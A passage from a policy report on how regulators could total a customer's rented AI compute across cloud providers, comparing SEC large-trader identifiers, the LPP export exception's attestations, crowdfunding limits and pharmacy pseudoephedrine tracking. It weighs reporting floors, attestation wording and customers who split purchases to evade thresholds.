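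The SEC's experience suggests that ordinary identity data may not be enough. Its older system for requesting trading records included the customer's name, address and tax number, but the SEC still found that it lacked a uniform identifier for whoever was behind the trades, especially when they used several accounts at several brokers. Part of the difficulty was that the account holder may not be the person choosing the trades, such as when an investment adviser trades for its clients. A company that rents chips for another firm to use would cause the same confusion.

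### How the SEC identifies large traders

In response, the SEC adopted rule 13h-1 in 2011. In 1990, after sharp market declines in 1987 and 1989, Congress had given it the power to track large traders, and the SEC had made two earlier proposals without adopting either. It proposed the final version in April 2010, a few weeks before many US stock prices suddenly collapsed and recovered on May 6. The SEC said that reconstructing even one busy day's trading could involve hundreds of millions of pieces of data.

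A large trader is anyone whose trades in exchange-listed stocks and options reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. The daily level was about 0.01% of the market when the SEC set it. Traders have to work out for themselves whether they have reached either level, and they may not subtract sales from purchases or split up their accounts to stay below the levels.

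The count covers everything that a parent company controls, and the SEC presumes control at 25% or more of the voting shares. This is close to Egan and Heim's test for the beneficial owners of a compute customer. Some financial groups objected that a parent often doesn't follow its subsidiaries' trading, and that sharing this information could weaken the barriers between them. The SEC replied that each subsidiary need only give the parent a total, without revealing what it had bought or sold. A parent could similarly add up the chips its subsidiaries used without learning what the subsidiaries ran on them.

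Once a trader reaches the threshold, it files Form 13H, which includes an organization chart and a list of the brokers where it has accounts. The SEC originally wanted every account number, but one investment adviser said it had more than 400,000. With the list of brokers, the SEC knows where to ask for details.

The SEC then issues an identification number. The trader must give it to every broker it uses and tell each one which accounts it covers. The broker attaches the number to those accounts, and when the SEC asks for the trader's records, each broker can find them under the same number. Traders can add three-digit suffixes to tell their divisions apart. When one large trader buys another, the acquired company can either switch to its parent's number or keep its own and have its trades carry both numbers.

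If a broker knows or has reason to know that a customer should have registered but hasn't, it must treat the customer as an "unidentified large trader". It keeps a record of the customer's name, address, tax number and account-opening date, and supplies these with the trades when the SEC asks. The SEC expected brokers to assign their own identifiers to such accounts. Brokers can protect themselves from liability for missing someone by having procedures to spot these customers, treat them as unidentified large traders and tell them that they may need to register. Brokers don't have to stop doing business with these customers, but Moomoo, an online broker, warns that it may restrict a customer to closing existing positions if they haven't supplied a number within 14 days of receiving a temporary one.

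Some brokers have not carried out these duties. *Large Trader Reporting*, from FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, says examiners found some firms that did not monitor for unidentified large traders and others that left the number off their reports.

### What a compute rule would have to change

The SEC's system has a serious weakness for a regulator worried about splitting. A broker deciding whether it has reason to know that a customer is a large trader needs to consider only the trades that go through it. If a customer makes $22 million of trades through one broker in a day, that broker should notice. If the customer instead makes $8 million of trades through each of three brokers, it has traded $24 million and must register, but none of the brokers has to notice if it fails to.

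A compute regulator could deal with this by requiring customers to provide the number well before they reach the threshold. Suppose every customer had to provide one before renting more than 100 H100s from any provider. The customer with 500 chips at each of three providers would have to give all three the same number, even though each sees only 66% of the 12 million TPP threshold. To exceed the threshold without needing a number, a customer would have to use at least eight providers. Many small customers would have to register, but only once, and the full checks would still apply only above the threshold.

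A compute rule would also need to treat foreign intermediaries differently than the SEC does. A US broker treats a foreign intermediary as its customer and doesn't have to identify the people trading through it. If the intermediary's trades reach the threshold, the broker tells the intermediary that it may have to register. Under a compute rule, the same approach would record a foreign reseller's chips under the reseller's number, with no link to the final customer. Requiring the reseller to collect its customers' numbers would fix this if the regulator could enforce the requirement abroad.

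For groups of companies, a combination of identifiers is probably best. The regulator would issue one number to the parent and keep a list of the LEIs and registration numbers of the companies under it. Providers could then check new customers against the list, which would make it easier to find a subsidiary that had not given its parent's number.

A 25% control test can put the same chips in several groups' totals. If two companies each own half of a joint venture with 800 H100s, both groups' totals would include all 800. This makes sense when the regulator is deciding which groups to check, because either owner might be able to use the chips. But adding the two totals to work out how much compute the country has would count those chips twice.

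### False matches and missed matches

A false match puts two unrelated customers under one identifier, while a missed match leaves one customer's records under separate identifiers. The table shows how each error affects where a customer falls relative to a threshold of 12 million TPP.

| Customers and their H100s | How the regulator links the records | Resulting totals (million TPP) | Above the threshold? |
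|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, 500 at each of three providers | All linked | 23.7 | Yes |
| The same customer | One record left out | 15.8 and 7.9 | Yes |
| The same customer | None linked | 7.9, 7.9 and 7.9 | No |
| Two unrelated customers, 400 each | Kept apart | 6.3 and 6.3 | No |
| The same two customers | Wrongly linked | 12.7 | Yes |

This customer is so far above the threshold that one missed match understates its compute by a third but still leaves it above the threshold. A second missed match makes it look like three ordinary customers. A customer with only 400 chips at each of two providers would appear to be below the threshold after a single missed match.

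Matching customers by name and address can produce many false matches even when each one is unlikely. If three providers have 1,000 customers each, there are 3 million pairs of records from different providers. A method that wrongly links one pair in 100,000 would produce about 30 false matches. If every provider records the same identifying number for a customer, the regulator doesn't need to guess, and false matches should come mostly from typing errors or customers giving someone else's number. A provider can catch many of these by checking the number against the registered name when the customer opens an account.

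Missed matches are harder to discover than false ones. A company that wrongly faces full checks has good reason to complain, and can show that it is unrelated to the other customer. If the regulator fails to connect a company's records, the company probably won't notice, and it won't report the error if it split its compute deliberately.

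## Asking the customer to state its total

Matching providers' records requires a shared measure, a shared identifier and someone to do the matching. The customer needs none of these, because it receives every provider's bill and knows which chips it owns. A rule can require the customer to add up its own compute and sign the total. But the accuracy of that total depends on the customer's honesty and bookkeeping, so the wording of the statement and the penalty for a false one matter a lot.

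### What goes into an attestation

An attestation states the customer's total across all providers on a given date, in whichever measure the threshold uses. The customer with 500 H100s at each of three providers would declare 1,500 H100s, or 23.7 million TPP. Each provider would see that the customer is above the 12 million TPP threshold, without learning who the other two providers are.

The parent company should sign the statement. A subsidiary in Singapore may not know what its sister company in Ireland rents, and if each signed only for itself, a group could stay below the threshold by adding subsidiaries. The person who signs also needs enough authority to demand figures from the whole group.

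How often the customer must sign again depends on what it is signing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, let chip buyers in close partner countries sign once because they were mostly making promises, such as not to rent out, without permission, enough compute for companies from outside those countries to train the most advanced models. Small buyers under a different exception had to certify that they had not yet reached an annual limit, which can stop being true with their next order.

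The rule must also specify when a provider may take the customer's word, which is usually whenever the provider has no reason to doubt it. If a customer declares that it uses no other provider, but its cluster constantly exchanges heavy traffic with outside machines, the provider should ask why. A customer that refuses to sign should get the full checks. Similarly, under the November 2026 export rule, a data center's refusal to answer questions counts against it.

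A customer that makes a false statement could be fined, lose its access to compute or, in serious cases, be prosecuted. A customer that splits its use to avoid checks can keep quiet until someone asks for its total. Once it has to sign a statement, it must either reveal the total or lie in writing, and a written lie is much better evidence of intent than a set of ordinary cloud contracts.

### The exception for small chip exports

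The closest precedent in AI hardware is the exception for small buyers in the AI Diffusion Rule, called License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP). The rule required a license to export advanced chips to any country, and LPP removed that requirement for quantities BIS considered too small to matter for national security. Companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo couldn't use it.

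The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) set the limit at 26.9 million TPP per calendar year for each final recipient, or at most 1,699 H100s. The limit covered shipments from all exporters together. A company that bought 600 H100s from each of three exporters in one year would have received 28.5 million TPP, which is over the limit, even though each exporter had shipped only about a third of the allowed amount.

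Suppose a Brazilian company wanted to buy 600 H100s. Before shipping them, the exporter had to obtain a signed certificate in which the company acknowledged the use of the exception, agreed not to pass the chips to prohibited users, and certified that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP under the exception that year. Because the order was larger than 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, the exporter also had to notify BIS in advance. It had 30 days after the export to email BIS a copy of the certificate. If the company reached its annual limit, it had to tell BIS itself as soon as the last shipment arrived.

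BIS would have received many certificates this way, but could not have calculated a total from them. The required wording included a general description of the chips and their export classification, but not the number of chips or the amount the recipient had received so far. BIS would have learned about large shipments from the advance notices, but a recipient could have bought 1,600 H100s in eight shipments of 200, each just small enough to need no notice.

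The total also left out chips that the recipient had rented, bought under an ordinary license or received in earlier years. A company could have received its full allowance in December and again in January, and had nearly 3,400 H100s within a few weeks. This may be acceptable in a rule that limits the flow of chips, but a threshold for compute held at one time needs a different count.

To stop groups from multiplying their allowance, BIS defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company, so four subsidiaries that each bought 1,000 H100s would have shared one limit. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chip companies, complained that this conflicted with export law's ordinary definition, the main party abroad that receives the goods. An exporter used to that definition might well have collected the certificate from the subsidiary, which may not know the group's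 total. A compute rule could avoid this confusion by calling the signer "the parent company".

A separate provision let a recipient based in a partner country have chips counted toward the limit of another company that would operate them. That makes sense if the operator controls the compute, but the exception required a certificate only from the owner, so the operator could have had chips added to its total without signing anything.

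The association also thought the limit was already out of date, because some members' products had almost quadrupled in TPP over two years. By the chip scores National Law Review lists, 26.9 million TPP covers 1,699 H100s but only 747 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 498 B300s. The association also objected that the exception excluded sales through distributors. BIS had wanted exporters to know who would end up with the chips, but the association argued that a manufacturer supplying a data center usually knows this anyway, because it has to understand the customer's networking and power needs.

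### How a truthful certificate could let too many chips through

The certificate was flawed because the recipient certified only that it *had not received* 26.9 million TPP. A recipient that had received 1,600 H100s, or 25.3 million TPP, could order 400 more, truthfully sign the certificate and end up with 31.7 million TPP once the shipment arrived.

The exception wouldn't have covered this shipment, because its limit applied to what exporters sent as well as what recipients certified. But the exporter would have had a true certificate on file and no sign of a problem. The recipient would have exceeded the limit without making a false statement, and BIS would have had a harder time holding the recipient responsible.

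BIS apparently meant to prevent this. In the rule's preamble, it wrote that the recipient must also certify that the shipment would not take the recipient over the limit, but the certificate in the regulation omits this requirement. The requirement would have stopped the order for 400 chips, though not two smaller orders placed at the same time.

Suppose the same recipient orders 90 H100s from each of two exporters. Either order alone would bring it to 1,690 chips, within the limit, but both together would bring it to 1,780, or 28.2 million TPP, which is over the limit. If the recipient counts only chips that have arrived, it could argue that both certificates were true when it signed them.

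| What the recipient certifies | One order of 400 chips | Two orders of 90 chips at once |
|---|---|---|
| We have not yet received 26.9 million TPP | True | True |
| This shipment will not take us over the limit | False | Arguably true for each |
| All our outstanding orders together will not take us over the limit | False | False |

Only the last wording covers both cases. Cloud customers could run into the same problem more often than chip buyers, because they can order from several providers in one afternoon and have the chips running by evening.

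### What happened to the exception

BIS gave the exception little time to work. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect in January 2025, but exporters didn't have to comply with most of it until May 15. That month, BIS announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

This removed most of the reason for using the exception. If BIS isn't enforcing the worldwide license requirement, a buyer in a country that needed no license before 2025 has little reason to sign a certificate to avoid one. But the older license requirements stayed in force, including those for most of the Middle East. So LPP may still have appealed to a company in a Middle Eastern country not under a US arms embargo, though an exporter might have hesitated to rely on part of a rule that BIS had promised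 to withdraw.

The regulation stayed on the books for another year and a half, until the November 2026 rule formally repealed it. The Vanguard USA quotes BIS as stating in the November rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". According to National Law Review, the new data center control has no license exceptions, so LPP has no direct successor under that control.

It is unclear whether anyone used LPP, but any use should have left a record. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025) gave exporters a code to enter in the government's electronic filing system when they relied on the exception. BIS could count the filings with that code and compare them with the certificates and notices it received by email. Even a handful of these records would show whether recipients understood what they were signing. Without such a count, LPP is useful mainly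 as an example of how to draft an attestation and provides no evidence about how honestly companies fill one in.

### Investors who report their own totals

US crowdfunding, where startups sell shares to the public through online platforms, has used a system of this kind. These companies often fail, so Congress limited how much each person may invest. Under the SEC's final rule, published in the Federal Register (2015), the limit applied to everything a person invested through crowdfunding in 12 months, across all companies. Someone who earned $50,000 a year and had a net worth of $105,000 could invest up to $2,500.

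If that person invested $2,500 through one platform and then went to another, the second platform would have no record of the first investment, so it has to ask about other investments. According to the rule's text on FindLaw, every time a platform accepts an investment, it must have a reasonable basis for believing that the investor is within the limit. But it may rely on what the investor declares about income, net worth and other crowdfunding investments unless it has reason to doubt the answer.

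The company selling the shares doesn't have to check either. Federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, let it rely on the platform's efforts, and the SEC added the condition that the company must not know the investor is over the limit. Because the platform in turn relies on the investor, nobody has to look at a record from another platform.

The SEC was stricter with the companies, which could raise no more than $1 million a year this way. It made each company use a single platform for an offering or for simultaneous offerings, partly because platforms would otherwise find it harder to tell whether the company was exceeding its limit. A compute regulator could hardly make each customer choose one cloud. Leading developers need several, and the rule would tie smaller customers to a provider that could then raise its prices.

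The Consumer Federation of America (2014), an association of consumer groups, strongly opposed letting investors certify their own totals. It pointed out that the original House bill had allowed this, but the final law made platforms responsible for enforcing the limits. It also expected many honest mistakes, especially from people who counted the value of their home in their net worth. It thought platforms would have a strong incentive not to look for information that could lose them a sale.

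The federation instead proposed a central database to which every platform would report its trades. According to the federation, the SEC had argued that it couldn't force platforms to use a database that didn't exist. The federation replied that one would never exist if platforms could go on relying on investors' statements for free. It suggested a deadline of perhaps three to five years, after which platforms could no longer rely on what investors told them about other platforms. The deadline would have given private companies or regulators time to build the database, and given platforms a reason to pay for it.

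Other commenters wanted platforms to collect information about investors' accounts elsewhere, and a few also wanted them to collect social security numbers. The SEC still let platforms rely on the investor's statement, under a provision that contains no deadline, but it accepted the federation's argument for tighter limits. The investor in the example could have put in $10,500 under the original proposal but only $2,500 under the final rule, so a single mistake or lie could cost much less.

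The SEC was also skeptical of another shared database that commenters had proposed, a list of companies that platforms had turned away. It didn't expect the list to add much investor protection, and it wanted each platform to make its own decision. That reasoning doesn't apply well to investors' totals, because a platform can judge for itself whether a company looks fraudulent, but it can't work out on its own what an investor bought on other platforms.

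A deadline like the federation's seems a good idea for compute. A regulator could start with attestations, which need almost no preparation, and set a date by which providers must have something better for their larger customers. Without a deadline, providers have little reason to help build a system that creates work for them and might reveal problems with customers they would rather keep.

Attestations call for more caution with compute than with crowdfunding, because the crowdfunding investment limit mainly protects the person who signs. An investor who lies about their other investments may lose more of their own savings, and a rule can tolerate some of that harm. A compute threshold is meant to protect other people from what the customer might do, so the customer most likely to lie is also the one it is most important to catch.

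A customer's honest total of its compute should be more accurate than an investor's honest total of their net worth, because the customer can read the chip models, quantities and dates from its invoices. The investor has to estimate the value of their assets and subtract the right debts.

### Writing a better attestation

Suppose a customer owns 100 H100s, rents 300 from each of Providers A and B, and now wants 100 from Provider C. It holds 11.1 million TPP, so under wording like LPP's it could truthfully declare that it was below 12 million and then go over. A better attestation would look more like this:

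| Part of the attestation | What the customer enters |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | The parent company and every company it controls |
| Running total | 700 H100s, 100 owned and 600 rented: 11.1 million TPP |
| Planned additions | 100 H100s from Provider C, starting in two weeks: 1.6 million TPP |
| Highest total expected in the next 90 days | 800 H100s: 12.7 million TPP |
| List of providers | A, B and C, with the chip models, quantities and dates at each |
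| Duty to update | A new statement before the total exceeds 12.7 million TPP |

The threshold would apply to the highest expected total. The customer has to include the new order and every other order it has placed, which closes the gap in LPP's wording. Using the expected total also gives Provider C time to carry out the full checks before the chips start running.

A stated maximum also suits customers who rent by the hour. A company whose use rises every morning and falls every night can't sign a new attestation each time, but it can declare the most it expects to use and update the attestation before exceeding that amount. To avoid updates, some customers will declare far more than they use, but this does little harm because an inflated figure can only lead to stricter checks.

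The customer should have to send its updated total to every provider that relied on the old figure. Otherwise, Provider C would know that the customer had passed the threshold while Providers A and B continued to apply lighter checks. The statement should also expire, perhaps after 90 days, so that even a customer with no plans to grow has to review its total a few times a year.

Many customers won't want to show Provider C how much they buy from A and B. They could give C only the totals and keep a list of providers, which the regulator could request if it doubted a total. The list is still worth preparing in advance because, unlike a bare total, it names the companies whose records an investigator can check for a match. Preparing it also makes an accidental omission less likely, because whoever fills in the form has to go through the contracts one at a time.

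Stating a total should take little work for most customers. A startup with two cloud accounts could probably complete the form in an hour. A large group with dozens of subsidiaries would need to collect figures from each, but it would be so clearly above the threshold that a rule could let it accept the full checks without calculating its total. The 100-chip minimum suggested for customer numbers could apply here too, which would exempt students and small firms.

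Attestations are also good for privacy, because the government doesn't need to keep a file on every company that rents chips. If a regulator asks for lists only when it has doubts, most of the detailed information stays with the customer.

### When a false statement pays

Lying pays if what the customer gains is worth more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery:

*gain from lying > chance of discovery × cost if discovered*

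This assumes a customer keeps its gain even if someone discovers the lie. The figures below are invented to show how differently the same rule affects two kinds of customer.

| Customer | Gain from lying | Chance of discovery | Cost if discovered | Expected cost | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to avoid paperwork | $20,000 | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 | No |
| Wants to hide its owners | $3 million | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 | Yes |
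| Wants to hide its owners | $3 million | 60% | $1 million | $600,000 | Yes |
| Wants to hide its owners | $3 million | 60% | $10 million | $6 million | No |

A modest penalty and a small chance of discovery are enough to deter a customer who would lie only to avoid paperwork. Most customers are probably like this, or would tell the truth without a penalty. For a customer hiding its owners, if the chance of discovery were 5%, getting caught would have to cost more than $60 million to make lying unprofitable. If the chance were 60%, the threshold would be $5 million. Comparing attestations with providers' records would raise the chance of discovery, so it would deter lying more than writing a larger fine into the law, particularly if nobody expects to get caught.

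Quarterly renewals might also help expose a false total. If each statement had an independent 5% chance of exposing the lie, the chance of discovery over two years would be about 34%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because if no one checks the first statement, probably no one will check the next seven.

Large fines also don't deter a customer that can't pay them. A shell company with $200,000 in the bank can lose at most $200,000, however large the fine. The LPP certificate required the name, title and signature of each person who signed for the recipient. A compute rule should require the same, and should penalize individuals who knowingly sign a false total. But these signers may live in a country where the regulator can't easily reach them.

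Cutting off access would be harder to escape. If every provider had to stop serving a customer that knowingly gave a false total, the customer would lose the compute it lied to get, even if it had no money and its directors were abroad. The regulator would need to let the customer explain first, since an honest company could forget a subsidiary's contract and shouldn't lose its business over it. The threat would be weaker against a customer that could start again under a new name, unless the providers checked who owned the new company.

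## Having providers report to a regulator that adds the figures

A false attestation can go undetected as long as nobody compares it with the providers' bills. Central aggregation avoids this problem because providers send the regulator figures from their bills and the regulator adds them.

### From a provider's report to a due diligence tier

Take the customer with 500 H100s at each of three providers, and the invented rule that requires full checks above 12 million TPP. The procedure would go like this:

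1. Each provider compares the customer's use with the reporting floor, the amount of use at one provider above which that provider must report it. If the floor is 100 H100s, all three must report.
2. Each provider sends the regulator the customer's identifier, the chip model, the number of chips and the rental dates.
3. The regulator groups the reports by identifier, puts subsidiaries with their parent and removes any chips that a reseller has also reported.
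4. It converts the chips into the measure that the threshold uses and adds them up: 1,500 × 15,832 is about 23.7 million TPP.
5. It compares the total with the threshold and tells all three providers to apply full checks.

The regulator sends back only the tier, because a provider doesn't need the total to know which checks to carry out. Provider A could still work out that the customer rents elsewhere, which is a problem if the customer rents from Provider A's rivals. To avoid three identical checks, the regulator could ask one provider to carry out the check and let the others rely on it. If the customer later gives up 800 chips, its total falls to 11.1 million TPP and the regulator has to tell the providers that lighter checks are enough again.

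The floor should apply to the total a customer rents from a provider across all its accounts. Otherwise, a customer could open six accounts and rent 90 chips on each, for a total of 540, without any account passing a floor of 100. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for noticing when one company poses as several customers. They think providers probably do this already, to stop customers from getting around their terms of service.

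### Routine reports or reports on suspicion

The main proposals for provider reporting include most, but not all, of this procedure. Under Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme, providers would verify customers whose compute use exceeded a threshold. The threshold would be roughly the compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and review the threshold regularly. If a customer reached the threshold before the provider had finished its checks, the provider would cut off the customer's access.

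Providers would keep records on every customer above the threshold but report only those that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. A customer might match because it was on the Entity List (a US export blacklist) or because nobody could tell where its money came from. Other possible signs are large flows of data to a country of concern and a request for far more compute than the most advanced models normally need.

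A customer that splits its compute may show none of these signs, and each provider may see too little use to start the checks. To address splitting, Egan and Heim propose that providers share information with each other. They don't propose that the government add up the providers' reports.

Heim and colleagues come closer to central aggregation in their 2024 paper. They call it crucial to standardize and aggregate reporting across providers, so that developers can't escape the rules by dividing their work. But they leave open when a provider should report. It could hand over records only when the regulator had legal grounds to ask for them, or report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The law could also require routine reports for large training runs. They suggest reporting only on suspicion as a way to protect privacy when providers check what developers have told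 the government.

Having providers report only suspicious orders wouldn't work against a customer who splits its compute among them. In the example, each provider receives an ordinary-looking order for 500 H100s, so none would report it. Only the total is suspicious, and nobody can calculate it until the reports arrive. Having providers report only when the regulator asks has a similar weakness, because the regulator must already know which customer to ask about. Such requests would work after a tip-off, or after an incident that investigators wanted to trace to a developer.

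Reports based on suspicion can also be wrong. A provider can guess what kind of work a customer is doing from data such as power draw and network traffic. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, but they warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. At that rate, checks on 400 harmless customers would produce about 20 false reports. A mistake in a routine report does less damage because the report doesn't accuse the customer of anything.

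Providers could use both kinds of report. They would routinely send the identifier, chip model, quantity and dates, which the regulator needs for the sum. They would send information about what the customer was running only if they suspected a violation.

Either way, the government would have to enforce the duty to report. Egan and Heim write that US regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, though customers also became more evasive. Missing reports are an especially serious problem for central aggregation, because the regulator can't tell a provider that failed to report from one that had nothing to report.

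### How low the reporting floor should be

A regulator could ask for a report on every customer or, because most customers are too small to matter, only on those whose compute use is above a floor. The maximum floor depends on the threshold, T, and the largest number of providers that a customer is likely to use, K.

If a customer's total is above T and it uses at most K providers, its average use per provider is more than T/K. At least one provider must supply that average or more, so a reporting floor of T/K guarantees at least one report on every such customer.

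Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations in any 12 months and K is 10. The floor is then 10^24 operations, which about 382 H100s could perform in 90 days at 34% utilization, or 94 in a year. A customer could use 1.1 × 10^24 operations at one provider and 0.99 × 10^24 at each of nine others. Its total would be just over 10^25, but only the first provider would report, so the regulator would see 11% of the total.

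To see nearly all of it, the regulator needs a lower floor. The most a customer can hide at one provider is an amount equal to the floor, F, so across K providers it can hide at most K × F. If the regulator is willing to miss a tenth of the threshold, it can solve for the floor:

*K × F = T/10, so F = T/(10K)*

With the same numbers, the floor is 10^23 operations. A customer above the threshold of 10^25 will have passed the floor with at least one provider, so at most nine providers' shares go unreported. Each is at most 10^23, so together they are at most 9% of the threshold. The regulator should therefore act when the reported sum reaches 90% of the threshold. Every customer above the threshold will have reached that level, but a few customers slightly below the threshold will also get full checks.

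A lower floor also brings in more reports on harmless customers. Nobody publishes how many customers each provider has at each level of use, so the last two columns of this table are based on invented figures: 50 customer accounts pass 10^24 operations in a year, a floor ten times lower brings in ten times as many accounts, and 20 of the reports always concern customers above the threshold.

| Reporting floor | Equivalent in H100s for 90 days | Most that a customer above 10^25 can leave unreported | Reports | Reports on harmless customers |
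|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 382 | 90% of the threshold | 50 | 30 |
| 10^23 | 38 | 9% | 500 | 480 |
| 10^22 | 4 | 0.9% | 5,000 | 4,980 |

Lowering the floor from 10^24 to 10^23 adds 450 reports and lets the regulator see much more. The next step adds 4,500 reports and reveals at most another 8% of the threshold. It would also add many people to a government database for renting four chips for a few months.

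The real number of reports could be lower. Egan and Heim expect most customers to use either very little compute or far more than the threshold, with few in between. If they are right, setting the floor somewhat below the threshold would add few reports. But a floor of 10^23 is a hundredth of the threshold. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, a customer reaches it after spending about $250,000, which a small startup or a university lab could afford.

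Reports on small customers should cost providers little, because software can produce them from billing records. The larger drawbacks are to privacy and accuracy, since the regulator could attach each extra record to the wrong customer. Some customers above the threshold will also be less worrying than their totals suggest. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as training the final version, so a lab could pass 10^25 operations in total without any single training run coming close to that number.

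### Asking about fewer customers

The regulator could avoid most of the extra reports in two steps. It would set the floor at T/K, which guarantees a report on every customer above the threshold, and then ask all the providers what else the reported customers rent. In the example, it would receive 50 reports and send each of the ten providers a list of at most 50 names. It would then have full totals for everyone who could be above 10^25 operations, and no records on the smaller customers.

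This takes longer, and every provider on the list learns that the named customers use substantial compute elsewhere. But it seems the better choice when the threshold is low. With a threshold of 12 million TPP and ten providers, a floor of T/(10K) is 120,000 TPP, so providers would have to report any customer with eight H100s, the number in a typical server. A floor of T/K is 1.2 million TPP, or about 76 H100s.

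Both versions depend on K being right, and the evidence for setting it at ten is limited. Heim and colleagues had much larger shares in mind when they doubted that a developer could find more than ten providers. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth takes only 382 H100s running for 90 days, and many more companies can supply that. To stay completely unreported, a customer would need 11 providers with the higher floor and more than 100 with the lower one.

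Renting under extra names has the same effect as renting from extra providers. A customer that uses three shell companies at each of ten providers can split its compute into 30 shares, and the regulator can't add them all together unless it knows that the shells belong to the same customer.

### What quarterly, monthly and real-time reports can still prevent

A correct total is of limited use if the regulator gets it after the customer has finished. The table shows how much time the regulator would have before a customer passed 10^25 operations. It assumes the customer starts on the first day of a reporting period, and that providers and the regulator need 15 days after the period ends to file and match the reports. In the real-time version, the regulator has a total after one day.

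| Customer's H100s across all providers | Passes 10^25 operations on day | Quarterly reports | Monthly reports | Real-time reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 229 | 124 days left | 184 days left | 228 days left |
| 6,000 | 57 | Too late | 12 days left | 56 days left |
| 20,000 | 17 | Too late | Too late | 16 days left |

Quarterly reports are enough for the customer with 1,500 chips if the regulator looks at the rate of use as well as the total. The first reports on this customer show only 3.9 × 10^24 operations, but the chip numbers and dates show that it will pass the threshold in about four months. With quarterly reports, the regulator can only investigate or penalize the two larger customers afterward, when each already has a trained model that it can copy and run elsewhere.

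The reporting floor has to cover the same 12 months as the threshold, however often providers report. If the floor were 10^24 operations but reset every month, a customer could use 9 × 10^23 operations a month at a single provider and reach 1.08 × 10^25 in a year without appearing in any report.

A threshold for capacity is harder to enforce in time, because a customer can pass 12 million TPP the moment its second contract starts. Only a check before the chips are switched on can prevent that. For large orders, the provider could report the contract when the customer signs it, which may be weeks before the chips become available. For customers who rent on demand and need a faster check, the regulator could approve a maximum for each customer, perhaps the highest expected total from its attestation, and give each provider a share of it. A provider would then ask the regulator again only when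 the customer wanted more than that provider's share, rather than every time the customer's use rose for an hour.

### How pharmacies add up purchases of cold medicine

US pharmacies already use a real-time system of this kind for pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that is also the main ingredient in most methamphetamine made in small American laboratories. A 2006 federal law limits each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month across all purchases. Customers must show identification, and sellers must keep a log.

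With separate logs, each pharmacy could see only its own sales, and police had to visit each one to find out how much a person had bought. Many states therefore joined the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which combines the logs. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how it works. The clerk enters the buyer's details and the amount, and the system looks up that person's purchases in every participating state. If the sale would take the buyer over a limit, the system displays an alert to stop the sale. The clerk can override the alert in some circumstances, such as a threat of violence.

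NPLEx has no reporting floor, because pharmacies have to report every box. States pay nothing for it because the manufacturers of the medicines fund it through their trade association, but GAO warned that they might eventually stop.

The system blocks hundreds of thousands of sales a year:

| Period | States | Completed purchases | Blocked purchases | Share of attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
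| 2011 | 11 | 15,479,147 | 435,406 | 2.7% |
| January to July 2012 | 17 | 18,729,125 | 500,031 | 2.6% |

Some of these sales were blocked for other reasons, such as the buyer being too young or having a conviction for making methamphetamine. A blocked sale also doesn't necessarily keep medicine from a laboratory. The buyer might have had a bad cold and lost track of how much they had bought, or might have sent a friend to buy the same box later.

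### What happened to the laboratories

Laboratory incidents, which include seizures of equipment and dump sites, fell from over 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007. Officials gave most of the credit to the new limits on sales. Incidents then rose again to more than 15,000 in 2010. GAO looked separately at the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest:

| State | Tracking began | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2011 |
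|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | June 2008 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 603 | 2,326 |

The real figures for 2011 may be even higher, because federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for much of that year and police had less reason to report them. GAO concluded that tracking helped enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of incidents.

These figures don't show that tracking made things worse, because incidents rose across the South and Midwest, and police also used the tracking data to find laboratories, which could have increased the count. In a more informative comparison, the Tennessee Comptroller (2013), whose office audits the state government, found that trends in Arkansas, Kentucky, Oklahoma and Tennessee were no different from those in other states with high methamphetamine production.

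Tennessee switched to NPLEx in 2012, and the Comptroller's office later reviewed the results. According to Drug Topics' *Pharmacy tracking has not slowed Tennessee meth production*, police seized 1,811 meth labs in 2012 and 1,485 in the first ten months of 2013, or about 150 a month in both years.

Oregon and Mississippi required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. Incidents fell in both states, and GAO thought the requirement had probably contributed. Under a prescription requirement, somebody has to approve the buyer even for a small purchase, whereas NPLEx lets most buyers through until purchases under the name on their identification reach the limit.

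### Buyers who recruit other buyers

Methamphetamine producers got around the limits mainly by paying other people to buy the medicine, a practice called smurfing. Each recruit bought no more than the legal amount, and the producer collected the boxes. The recruits included family members, students, homeless people and gang members. A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100, so recruits were easy to find.

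Others used false identification. In 2012, police in Tennessee found a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine. NPLEx had blocked only one of their purchases. Eight people could have bought 648 grams in that time under their own names, so the false IDs may have been more useful for hiding who was buying than for getting around the limit.

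NPLEx totaled purchases correctly in these cases, but it grouped them by name, and the producer's name wasn't on them. False IDs also made the records less useful in court. GAO reports that prosecutors increasingly wanted eyewitnesses or surveillance before filing charges.

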